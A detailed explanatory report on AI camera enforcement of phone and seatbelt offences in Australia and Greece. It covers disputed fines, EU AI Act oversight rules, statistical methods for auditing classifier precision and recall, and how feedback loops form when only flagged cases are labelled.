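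An adjudicator looking at Burton's image would have seen a belt under a passenger's arm and approved the fine. Neither a third adjudicator nor a weekly audit of the images would have helped, because the photograph does not show what the driver knew. The state could have prevented the fine by changing the adjudicators' instructions or the law on passengers. The overturned cases would make poor training examples of "no offence", because the belts in them were misplaced.

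Julie Freeman, the opposition's road safety spokeswoman, asked in parliament how many cases prosecutors had dropped and what was wrong with the evidence. According to her media release, *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (Freeman, 2026), she received no count because of "the complexity of the question". The release is a partisan source, but the vendor would need the same information to identify any false alarms among the dropped cases.

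She also asked about the people who had simply paid. A driver who paid a fine in November 2025 for a passenger's misplaced seatbelt may have had the same defence as a driver whose case police dropped the next year. When corrections start with a complaint, identical cases can have different outcomes unless officials go back and search for the others.

### The position in December 2026

Western Australia has continued to expand the programme. Its government said the cameras were making roads safer after 300,000 drivers were fined in 12 months, according to Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026). That total presumably includes speeding and phone offences. 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026) reported that four more fixed cameras were due to start issuing fines on 1 December, and that Taylor's group responded by calling the technology "robo-debt on wheels".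 The phrase refers to an automated federal debt-recovery scheme that a court found unlawful. Taylor said there had been roughly 85,000 seatbelt fines so far.

The state gave drivers six months of caution notices before those new cameras began fining them for phones and seatbelts. This should mean fewer people collect several fines before they know about a camera. It may not solve the problem, since the original cameras also had a caution period and repeat fines still followed. Whitby has asked the Road Safety Commissioner to review all types of traffic infringement, and expects the review to finish in 2027.

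These measures all affect fines or drivers. Cancellations, dropped prosecutions and caution notices don't change which images the software flags, and the review may not either. That may be the right response if most of the disputed images do show misplaced belts. It also means that a year of appeals in Western Australia has produced no public evidence that the model has become more accurate.

### A missing word in Canberra

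The Australian Capital Territory had a larger failure, caused by a legal document rather than by image recognition. Its cameras started detecting seatbelt offences in November 2025, but the document authorising them covered only phone offences. WhichCar reported that officials noticed in 2026, after issuing about 13,000 seatbelt fines. They stopped for about two weeks, corrected the document and resumed.

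Josh Rynehart, who heads the agency responsible, said the question was whether a court would admit the evidence, "not whether the evidence is correct". Courts had upheld all 20 of the seatbelt fines that drivers contested. About 6,500 people had already paid, and the agency considers their cases settled.

Case reviewers could not have found this error by looking at a photograph. If the territory had cancelled every affected fine, its cancellation rate for that period would have been 100 per cent, even if the software had made no mistakes.

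### Empty seats and a scratched ear in Athens

Greece's pilot produced clearer examples of software misreading a picture. According to Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026), the cameras around Athens flagged about 13,000 cases in April and May 2026. Police had reviewed 5,500 of them and upheld 400. The numbers come from leaked data, and Carscoops warns that Greek media had misread the failure rates.

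Police upheld 400 of the 5,500 cases they had reviewed, or about 7 per cent. To Vima reported that 90 to 95 per cent of the recorded violations were incorrect. Carscoops put the approval rate at 3 per cent, which is misleading because it is a share of all 13,000 cases, including 7,500 that nobody had yet reviewed. Even the 7 per cent rate understates the software's accuracy, since 3,800 of the rejected cases relied on average speed between two cameras, a method that Greek law does not yet support. Without those cases, police upheld 400 of 1,700, or about 24 per cent.

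That is well above the rate in Queensland and Victoria, where about 4 per cent of flagged cases end in a fine. The comparison is rough, because the thresholds and the mix of offences differ and Australian reviewers also reject unclear pictures. But it shows that a high rejection rate is not enough to judge a model by, since even a good model can have one if the threshold is low. A low threshold also requires enough reviewers, and Athens evidently had too few.

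In some of the remaining 1,300 rejections, the software had mistaken dark objects for phones or misread drivers who were vaping or changing gear. It also reported unbelted passengers in empty seats, and missing belts where a dark shirt hid the strap. The cameras also lack context, so a driver who enters a bus lane to let an ambulance pass looks the same as one who is breaking the rule.

Carscoops describes some of these cases as fines. But To Vima reported that police are supposed to check the images before notices go out, which means drivers probably never received notices for many of the mistakes. Where officers rejected the images, case review worked, and those images could be useful training examples. Images of empty seats are particularly useful because the correct label is obvious and doesn't depend on the law or on what the driver knew.

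At least one mistake got through. Interia's *Kamery z AI kontrolują ruch drogowy. Mandat za... drapanie po uchu* reports that a driver received an electronic notice for using a phone, which carried a €350 fine and the loss of his licence for 30 days. He denied it and asked the police for the image. It showed him scratching his ear, and the police cancelled the penalty. Either an officer had approved the picture or the notice had gone out before anyone checked it properly. An officer's error would call for better reviewing, for reasons that experiments on automation bias help explain, while a notice sent too early would call for a stricter procedure. In both cases the image should also go back to the engineers, labelled "hand, no phone".

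The Greek government reported much better figures. By the end of May, authorities had issued 2,453 digital fines, drivers had objected to 420, and officials had accepted 52 of the objections (12 per cent of objections and about 2 per cent of fines), according to Proto Thema's *More than 2400 digital traffic fines issued through Greece's smart camera system* (2026). The total combines the pilot with cameras that Athens' bus company uses to catch vehicles in bus lanes, so it doesn't show how accurate the phone and seatbelt software is. Carscoops reported that most of the accepted objections concerned medical emergencies, which are again facts about the trip that the software could not detect.

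Greek drivers won 12 per cent of their objections and Western Australian drivers won 60 per cent. These rates aren't a reliable way to compare the accuracy of the software in the two places, because about one Greek driver in six objected, compared with one in sixteen in Western Australia, and the two governments cancelled fines for different reasons.

By late July, the minister for digital governance, Dimitris Papastergiou, said the existing system was running without its early technical problems, according to Madata.GR's *Στους δρόμους της Αθήνας οι 388 «έξυπνες» κάμερες* (2026). Another 388 cameras were about to begin operating in the Athens region. His statement could equally refer to repaired equipment or a retrained model.

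### What the EU AI Act requires

Greece is in the European Union, whose Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has rules on human oversight and feedback loops. These rules apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Those people should also remain aware of automation bias. An officer in Athens could therefore reject the picture of the scratched ear, but the article sets no limit on how often officers may approve such pictures by mistake. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Western Australia's use of two adjudicators is therefore stricter than what Article 14 would require for a seatbelt camera.

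Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the data those systems later learn from. Developers must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain. A model that learned only from the cases it had flagged would be an obvious candidate for these requirements.

However, neither article probably covers an ordinary phone or seatbelt camera. The Act lists its high-risk uses in an annex. The law enforcement entries include tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend. These entries concern criminal offences, but many European countries treat minor traffic offences as administrative matters. Another entry covers safety components for managing road traffic, which does not naturally describe a camera that issues fines. A system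 that also identified people by their faces could fall under the biometric rules.

The phrase "continue to learn" most naturally describes a model that updates itself while in use, so it may not cover periodic retraining. A vendor that retrains its model offline and then releases a fixed new version could argue that it has made a new product. For a high-risk system, a substantial change of that kind can trigger a fresh assessment before release, so the vendor would still face some scrutiny. But the new version can inherit the same gaps from selective labels as a model that learns continuously, so the legal distinction fits the technical problem poorly.

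Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the annex.

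## What a weekly sample can and cannot measure

The percentage of decisions on which the software and people agree is a poor summary of a weekly check like Queensland's, because a model that never flagged anybody would score higher than the real one. By the Queensland Audit Office's counts, about 0.055 per cent of the software's assessments in 2024 ended in a fine, so such a model would have matched the final outcome 99.9 per cent of the time. The real software matched it only about 98.8 per cent of the time, because most of the cases it flagged did not end in a fine.

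The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments that people had already labelled. It classified nearly 95 per cent of them correctly, but it missed two-thirds of the toxic comments, and 42 per cent of the comments it removed were harmless. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall, because a company that can choose its own metric may pick the most flattering one.

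### Why precision is cheap and recall is expensive

Auditors can estimate precision from flagged cases alone, and case reviewers already label these. If auditors recheck n flagged cases and a share p are offences, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is √(p(1 − p)/n). On the invented road, where precision is 20 per cent, rechecking 400 cases gives a standard error of 2 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in 95 samples out of 100, is about 16 to 24 per cent. Victoria's case reviewers produce nearly 40,000 labels a week, so its programme could calculate a much narrower interval with almost no extra work.

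Recall also depends on the misses, which are scattered among the rejected images:

recall = offences caught ÷ (offences caught + rejected images × miss rate)

The miss rate here is the share of rejected images that contain an offence. Auditors need a random sample of about 96(1 − m)/m images to estimate a miss rate m to within a fifth of its value, with 95 per cent confidence. If 1 rejected image in 10,000 contains an offence, they need about 960,000 images, which would take 18 years to audit at 1,000 a week.

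Wei and colleagues aimed for the same margin of error, a fifth of the estimated rate. Toxic comments made up 4.1 per cent of what their filter let through, so the formula gives a manageable sample of about 2,250 comments. Even with that sample, the interval for recall would run from 29 to 38 per cent.

### When the audit finds nothing

If the miss rate is 1 in 10,000, most weekly audits of 1,000 rejected images would find no misses. The chance that a sample of n rejected images includes at least one miss is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, where m is the miss rate, which gives about 9.5 per cent here. No single sample of this size could produce the correct estimate, because auditors would estimate the rate at zero if they found no misses and at 1 in 1,000, ten times too high, if they found one.

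A sample with no misses puts an upper limit on the miss rate, m. The usual limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate at which a sample of n items would contain no misses only 5 per cent of the time, so it solves (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05. The solution is very close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Drug companies use the rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

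If an audit of 1,000 rejected images finds no missed offences, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Queensland's software rejected 205.7 million assessments in 2024, so at that rate it would have missed about 617,000 offences, compared with 114,000 fines. Its recall, the share of offences it catches, could therefore be anywhere from about 16 to 100 per cent.

The same arithmetic can show that a sample is too small to support a claim that something never occurs. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* describes a search for markers of liver cancer that never appear in healthy tissue. By one criterion, 981 candidates seemed to qualify. Only 8 qualified once the rule of three was applied, because there were too few healthy samples to show that the rest were absent.

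Lawyers face a similar problem when they use software to find relevant documents for a court case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate the share of relevant documents among the rejected ones to within 2 percentage points. For Queensland's rejected assessments, 2 per cent would be 4.1 million. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of implying that such margins apply to recall. Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that sampling errors matter most when the collection is large and few of its documents are relevant.

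### Getting more from the same labels

The simplest remedy is to pool the weekly samples. A year of audits covers 52,000 rejected images, and if 1 in 10,000 is a miss, the auditors should find about five. Five misses scale up to about 20,000 across all of Queensland's rejected images, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 6,400 to 46,000. Recall would then be between 71 and 95 per cent, which is a useful result.

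But it's an average over the whole year, and it means little unless the auditors know which software and threshold each camera was using. Victoria didn't know this for 21 months. The labels also have to be almost perfect. If auditors wrongly saw a phone in 1 of every 1,000 images without one, they would report ten false misses for every real one.

Auditors can also concentrate on images that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likeliest. In stratified sampling they divide the rejected images into groups by score, sample each group at its own rate, and weight the results:

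estimated misses = sum over the groups of (images in the group × misses found ÷ images labelled)

If a group is sampled at 1 in 40, each miss found in it counts as 40 misses. This weighting keeps the estimate right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as every image had a known chance of selection.

How auditors divide their labels greatly affects the precision of their estimate. Suppose a million images rejected in a week contain 100 misses, 80 of them among the 20,000 images closest to the threshold. The table shows the standard error as a percentage of the true number of misses.

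| 1,000 labels a week | One week | A year pooled |
|---|---|---|
| All drawn at random | 316% | 44% |
| 500 near the threshold, 500 elsewhere | 206% | 29% |
| 900 near the threshold, 100 elsewhere | 445% | 62% |

The even split cuts the error by about a third. Ordinary random sampling would need more than twice as many labels to do the same. The lopsided split is worse than random sampling because it leaves only 100 labels for the other 980,000 images. Each miss found there counts as 9,800 misses, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the auditors happen to find one.

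Gains can be larger when the scores predict errors well. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divided cases into groups and made the riskier cases in each group more likely to be chosen. On a company dataset where the model was wrong 0.44 per cent of the time, 500 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 3,000 random ones. They estimated the overall error rate, which is easier than counting misses alone. On a small breast-cancer dataset, choosing cases by risk without grouping them did slightly worse than random sampling.

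*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports that sampling equally from ten score bands cut the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. Wei and colleagues reduced the number of labels they needed by up to half. They recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each group before deciding how to divide the remaining labels among the groups.

These methods can fail badly when the model is confidently wrong. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on 142,404 card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. They labelled 2.5 per cent of the transactions and calculated intervals that should have contained the true fraud rate 95 per cent of the time. The intervals contained it only 63 to 82 per cent of the time when the model's uncertainty guided the sampling, compared with 92 per cent for uniform sampling.

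The model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1 per cent. The researchers suspect that samples that happened to miss them produced estimates that were too low and intervals too narrow. In road enforcement, the equivalent might be a way of holding a phone that the model has never learned to recognise. Reserving some labels for a random draw may not prevent this, because all the guided methods already spread half of their sampling evenly over the data.

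Planting known offences avoids the search for rare cases. Staff could drive past a camera holding dummy phones, or insert labelled images into the stream. If the software flags 270 of 300 planted offences, its recall on them is 90 per cent, with an interval from about 87 to 93 per cent. But staff may hold a phone more visibly than a driver trying to hide one, so recall on real offences could be much lower. Planting is probably more useful as a weekly test for sudden faults than as a measure of recall. Staged drives are better for this test because inserted images would not reveal a fogged lens.

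### Combining the model's labels with people's

Prediction-powered inference uses the model's answers for every image, then corrects them with a small human sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the method. For prevalence, the estimate is:

prevalence = model's rate over all images − (model's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample)

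Suppose the software flags 4.2 per cent of all vehicles in a week. In a random sample it flags 4 per cent, and human reviewers find offences in 1 per cent of the same vehicles. The software's rate is 3 points too high in the sample, and subtracting 3 points from 4.2 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 1.2 per cent. This estimate is right on average even if the model is badly biased, provided that the sample is random and the engineers did not train the model on it.

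How many labels this saves depends on how closely the model's answers follow people's. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) puts the saving, as a rule of thumb, at about R², the share of the variation in the true answers that the model explains. On the invented road, R² is only about 0.15 because four out of five flags are false alarms, and the formula above would even produce a wider interval than the human labels alone.

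*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the model's answers by a weight, chosen from the data, that shrinks when those answers are unreliable. The auditors would then need about 15 per cent fewer labels. With the higher threshold, at which the model flagged 100 vehicles and 60 were offenders, the reduction would be about 36 per cent. Auditors could use the higher threshold in their calculations without changing which drivers the cameras flag.

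Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extended the method to recall, including for samples drawn more heavily from some groups:

recall = recall in the human sample + w × (model-based recall over all images − model-based recall in the sample)

Model-based recall uses the model's own predicted probabilities in place of the true labels, and w is again a weight chosen from the data. The first term still comes from offences that people found, so the method helps little when an audit found no misses.

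### Telling a change from bad luck

Weekly figures vary even when nothing has changed. With 400 rechecked cases and a true precision of 20 per cent, results between 16 and 24 per cent are ordinary. Raising an alert whenever a week fell outside that range would produce two or three false alerts a year. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compared several methods for repeated checks of a model, and found that naive methods gave many false alerts while cumulative-sum methods kept the false-alert rate close to the intended 5 per cent.

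A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is a control chart that adds up small shortfalls from week to week. To detect a fall in precision, the auditor calculates:

this week's total = the larger of 0 and (last week's total + normal precision − allowance − this week's precision)

The allowance stops ordinary dips from adding up, and the auditor raises an alert when the total passes a limit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common settings of half a standard deviation for the allowance and four standard deviations for the limit. In this example, these settings are 1 and 8 percentage points.

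If precision falls from 20 to 18 per cent, this chart takes about eight weeks on average to raise an alert. An alert triggered only by a single week 6 points below normal would take about 44 weeks. While precision is steady, the chart gives a false alert about once every six and a half years. A lower limit would shorten the delay but cause more false alerts.

Misses are too rare to chart in this way. There are about five a year, so an auditor might raise an alert at ten or more. That rule would give a false alert in about 4 per cent of years, and if the miss rate doubled, it would give no alert in about 41 per cent of years.

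### When precision falls but the model has not changed

A genuine fall in precision can also have nothing to do with the model, as when offences on the invented road fell by half. The size of the fall depends on recall (r), on prevalence (π) and on the share of innocent drivers that the model flags (a):

precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + a(1 − π))

Victoria's published offending rate fell from 0.69 to 0.47 per cent over two years. If those figures reflect the true prevalence, and the software flags 90 per cent of offenders and 1 per cent of innocent drivers, its precision falls from about 38 to 30 per cent.

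The change can be much faster than that. South Australia Police's *Mobile phone detection cameras making their mark* (2024) reports that phone offences fell from 0.42 per cent of vehicles in the last 30 days of a warning period to 0.23 per cent in the first month of fines. On the same assumptions, precision would drop from about 28 to 17 per cent. Six months later, detections at the camera sites were down 86 per cent from about 1,300 a day, according to the Premier of South Australia's *Mobile phone use by drivers down with new cameras*. An engineer who saw only the fall in precision might retrain the model unnecessarily.

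A second chart, of false alarms per 1,000 vehicles, would help. In the Victorian example, this rate stays at about 9.9 because nearly all drivers are innocent in both periods. It would rise if the software began to mistake more wallets for phones.

Better driving and worse recall look the same on both charts. If prevalence had stayed at 0.69 per cent and recall had dropped from 90 to 61 per cent, case reviewers would have seen the same number of offences, virtually the same number of false alarms and the same 30 per cent precision as if drivers had improved. To tell the two apart, someone would have to audit the rejected images or plant images of known offences.

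### Keeping the measurement sample out of training

Suppose a year of audits finds five offences the model missed, and engineers retrain the model on them. The new version flags all five. If the auditors measured recall again on the same images, they would get 100 per cent, though the model might miss just as many offences in new traffic.

Using the same labels to fit a model and to correct its answers also makes the stated uncertainty too small. In simulations reported in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 95 per cent intervals that used 200 labels in this way contained the true value only 87.1 per cent of the time. With 400 labels, they contained it 93.6 per cent of the time, so the problem is worse for small samples. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this happens because a model's errors look artificially small on data it has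 already learned from.

One solution is to split the labels into parts, train a version of the model on all but one part, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. In the simulations with 200 labels, this brought coverage back up to 94.0 per cent. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found that the approach also gave narrower intervals than setting aside half of the labels for training.

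Choosing a threshold on a sample and then quoting the accuracy from that sample is a similar mistake. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied models that decide a case alone when their confidence passes a threshold, with a promised level of accuracy for those cases. Thresholds that only met the target on the calibration sample fell short of the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method that required a statistical safety margin achieved it in all 190. One model's threshold, set on English text with a promised accuracy of 95 per cent, reached that level in only 8 of 51 other language settings. A camera threshold tested at one site may also need testing at others.

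A programme that can't label separate samples for measurement and training can use the same sample for both, as long as it measures first. The auditors use the week's sample to measure the current version of the model, then give the labels to the engineers for training. The auditors then test both the old and new versions on a later week's sample, so that a change in traffic isn't mistaken for a difference between the models.

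## Why learning only from flagged cases leaves misses uncorrected

Reviewers in Queensland and Victoria label tens of thousands of images a week, all of which the software has flagged. Retraining on those labels could teach a model to tell wallets from phones, but it is much less likely to teach the model about the offences it misses. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve that. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this kind of partial feedback for decades, mostly using patients, loan applicants and a hypothetical example about apples. Their results show fairly precisely what a feedback loop has to add before it can correct misses.

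### Selective labels and verification bias

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) explains the problem using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases them. Judges tend to release people who seem safe, so a model that predicts well for released defendants may predict badly for those who were detained. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

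*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which statisticians can still recover a model's accuracy. First, labels must be missing at random, so that labelled and unlabelled cases with the same recorded data are equally likely to be offences. Second, there must be overlap, so that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. Bail data often fail the first condition because a judge may notice things in court that nobody records. Camera data avoid that problem because the software decides from the image alone, but they lack overlap because cases below the threshold have no chance of getting a label.

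Reweighting the existing labels can't repair this. It usually means giving extra weight to kinds of cases that were rarely labeled, but kinds that were never labeled have no examples to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, discuss why standard corrections often fail even when the model has all the relevant information. They propose drawing on cases where experts consistently make the same decision. That could help in medicine, where a doctor has usually seen the patients who went untested, but not with rejected traffic images, which nobody looks at.

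Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The lenient judges' cases show what happened to defendants whom stricter judges would have kept in jail. A camera programme could copy this by running a few cameras at a lower threshold. It would then find offences that score just below the usual threshold, but would still miss those that score far below it.

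Doctors call a version of this problem verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain it with an invented group of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91 per cent.

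But doctors took biopsies from three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. Begg and Greenes's method scales each group back up to its full size. That gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan's recall is really about 57 per cent. The method assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy.

Cameras are an extreme case of this. On the invented road from earlier, case reviewers would know about only the 80 offences the model flagged, so the model's apparent recall would be 100 per cent instead of 80 per cent.

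### A phone in the lap

Suppose drivers commit 2,000 phone offences a week, 1,000 with the phone at the ear and 1,000 with it in the lap. The model flags 90 per cent of the ear cases and 10 per cent of the lap cases, and reviewers confirm them all. The engineers receive 900 ear cases and 100 lap cases for retraining. Lap cases are half of all offences but only a tenth of the confirmed ones.

At the end of the week the engineers have two candidate versions to compare with the current one. These rates are also invented.

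| Version | Ear cases flagged | Lap cases flagged | Recall if 10% of offences are lap cases | Recall on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 10% | 82.0% | 50% |
| A | 93% | 5% | 84.2% | 49% |
| B | 88% | 30% | 82.2% | 59% |

Version A scores best of the three on test images in the same proportions as the confirmed offences, but worst on the road. Even if nobody compares versions, training pushes the model towards Version A's behaviour, because it reduces errors on the available examples, and nine-tenths of the confirmed offences are ear cases.

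If the engineers release version A, reviewers will confirm 930 ear cases and 50 lap cases in the second week. Lap cases will make up only 5 per cent of that week's confirmed offences, so they will count for even less in the next round of retraining. The total will have fallen from 1,000 to 980, and the department could easily mistake the drop for better driving.

Retraining might instead produce something closer to version B, since a hundred lap images might be enough for a good model to learn what a phone in a lap looks like. But case review gives the engineers little reason to prefer B. Testing on the confirmed images would be even more misleading. The current version flagged all 1,000 of them, so it would score 100 per cent, while version B could score 98 per cent at most.

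Engineers can make the problem worse by labelling every rejected image "no offence". They might do this because the model also needs examples of innocent drivers, and nearly all rejected images show them. Nine out of ten images of a phone in the lap would then enter the training data with the wrong label. If the model couldn't distinguish these from the 100 it had flagged, it would learn that a phone in the lap is an offence only 10 per cent of the time.

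Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a single round of retraining on selective labels can take a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow. Their example has two groups, one with 10 per cent of the cases and the other with 90 per cent. Every case is a positive, which here would mean an offence. The model has one setting, which can be zero or above, and raising it increases the small group's scores and lowers the large group's.

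With labels for everyone, the best setting is zero. But at any setting above zero, the model flags only the small group, and every flagged case is an offence. Retraining on those cases pushes the setting to its maximum. The model then has 100 per cent precision but 10 per cent recall. A department that looked only at case reviews would think the model was perfect, because the reviews leave out the 90 per cent of offences it misses.

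They also suggest a remedy that uses the features of unlabelled cases. Engineers set upper and lower limits on the probability that each case is a positive, then train the model against an approximation of the worst case within those limits. The resulting model can differ from one trained on full labels by only a bounded amount, and that bound shrinks as the limits tighten. In their lending experiments, this method closely matched retraining with every label. But without some evidence about the rejected cases, the only safe limits are 0 and 100 per cent.

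### Adding a 1 per cent audit

A random audit can supply that evidence. In the first week, the rejected images include 100 ear cases and 900 lap cases. If auditors label a random 1 per cent of rejected images, they should find about one ear case and nine lap cases. Each audited image had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so the engineers give it a weight of 100 in training. Flagged cases keep a weight of 1 because reviewers check them all.

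The weighted training data contain 1,000 ear cases (900 + 100) and 1,000 lap cases (100 + 900), the same even split as on the road. With those weights, version B would score 59 per cent and version A 49 per cent, so the engineers would choose B.

*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same remedy for AI systems in which a quick model decides which actions go ahead. If that model scores an action too low, the action never happens and nothing corrects the score. Auditing suppressed actions at a known rate gives each one at least that chance of being labeled. In the paper, the audit rate must not depend on the model's scores, a stricter rule than stratified sampling needs.

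The correction is right on average but very noisy. In about 19 weeks out of 20, the audit would find between 4 and 15 lap cases, so the weighted total could be from 500 to 1,600. Cronin and Vickers warn about this noise. In their cancer example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected recall from 77 to 87 per cent. When they simulated screening 5,000 people, with a definitive test for only a tenth of them, the corrected measure of accuracy was about as precise as one from a study of 100 people who had all been tested.

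Noise is a problem for training too, because nine images now have as much influence as 900. If three of them showed the same grey van, the model might learn more about vans than about phones. Engineers could limit the largest weights or pool several weeks of audits. It may be better still to use the nine images to find out what the model overlooks. Once engineers know that it misses phones in laps, they can stage a few thousand photographs of them, which would teach the model far more than nine heavily weighted examples. A separate problem is that auditors need to check many more images when misses are rarer than they are here.

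### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have worked out how often a learner needs to check cases it would otherwise reject. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, imagined a learner that receives apples one at a time and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For a camera, tasting corresponds to flagging, and a good apple to an offence.

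A learner that always follows its current best guess can fail badly under these rules. If it starts out classifying green apples as bad, it discards every one and never gets the feedback that would correct the mistake. The number of errors then grows in proportion to the number of green apples.

The remedy is to taste some of the apples it would discard, chosen at random. Take a learner that would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses if it found out the truth about every apple. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the result of Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. Over T apples, the expected number of mistakes under apple-tasting rules is at most:

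M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The square root comes from balancing wasted tastings against discarded good apples. If the learner tastes each apple it would discard with probability p, it wastes at most about pT tastings on bad apples. It also discards about 1/p good apples for each mistaken belief it needs to correct, or M₋/p in all. The sum of these two amounts is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), where both equal √(T × M₋).

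For example, suppose the learner would make at most 20 false alarms and 4 misses with full information. Over 10,000 apples, it should taste 2 per cent of the apples it would otherwise discard, and it can expect at most 420 mistakes. Over a million apples, the best tasting rate falls to 0.2 per cent and the limit rises to 4,020 mistakes. The limit per 1,000 apples therefore falls from 42 mistakes to 4, so the learner improves, but much more slowly than with full information.

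No method can avoid this cost in general. Raman and colleagues showed that when one of the learner's candidate rules fits the apples perfectly, the unavoidable number of mistakes stays constant, grows with √T or grows with T, depending on the set of rules. Mistakes grow with √T if exactly one variety out of infinitely many is good, because the learner has to keep tasting to find it. If instead exactly one variety is bad, the learner can taste everything until it meets that variety, so it makes only one mistake. Traffic enforcement is closer to the first case, since offences are rare and may take a form the model has never learned.

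They also answered a question about noisy labels that Helmbold and colleagues had left open. Even with noisy labels, a learner can keep its number of mistakes close to that of the best available rule, with an excess that grows only slightly faster than √T. This matters for cameras because two careful reviewers can disagree about how to label a blurred hand.

The learner doesn't have to choose at random. Chase and Mehalel's *Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents a method without randomness that works whenever a random one does, though with a somewhat higher limit on mistakes. In an audit, random selection also gives each image a known chance of being selected, which the weights require.

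Letting the learner choose which case to consider next sometimes helps. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) compares this to an employer choosing which applicants to interview. For some sets of rules, the number of mistakes then stays constant or grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases, but for others it still grows roughly with the square root. A department that let its engineers search the rejected images for likely misses might therefore learn faster, but it couldn't always avoid making many mistakes while exploring.

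The apple-tasting model counts a wasted tasting as a full mistake, equal to a miss. A wasted check does less harm in a camera programme, because an auditor spends only a few seconds on a rejected image of an innocent driver, and the driver never receives a fine. The argument for checking rejected images is therefore stronger for traffic cameras than in the model, although keeping those images intrudes on drivers' privacy, which the model does not account for.

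### Patrols and recorded crime

The model described so far chooses among images that a camera has already taken, but a similar loop can affect where the authorities look in the first place. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled a single police officer who visits one of two areas each day. An urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area, represents the recorded crime. Each morning the officer draws a ball, goes to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in.

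Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Chance in the early draws determines where it settles, and the system never detects that the crime rates are equal.

The result is worse if the rates differ even slightly. With crime rates of 10 per cent in one area and 11 per cent in the other, the urn eventually sends the officer to the second area every day. The officer records more crime there because the patrols go there, and those records then justify more patrols.

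Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. Patrols assigned in proportion to crime would have spent 56.7 per cent of their time in the area with more crime. The simulated patrols ended up spending all their time there.

Reports from residents reduce the problem, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60 per cent of patrols. That is only 3 points too many, so this independent evidence removes most of the error in this model. Phone enforcement has no similar source of evidence, since residents rarely report a stranger for texting at the wheel.

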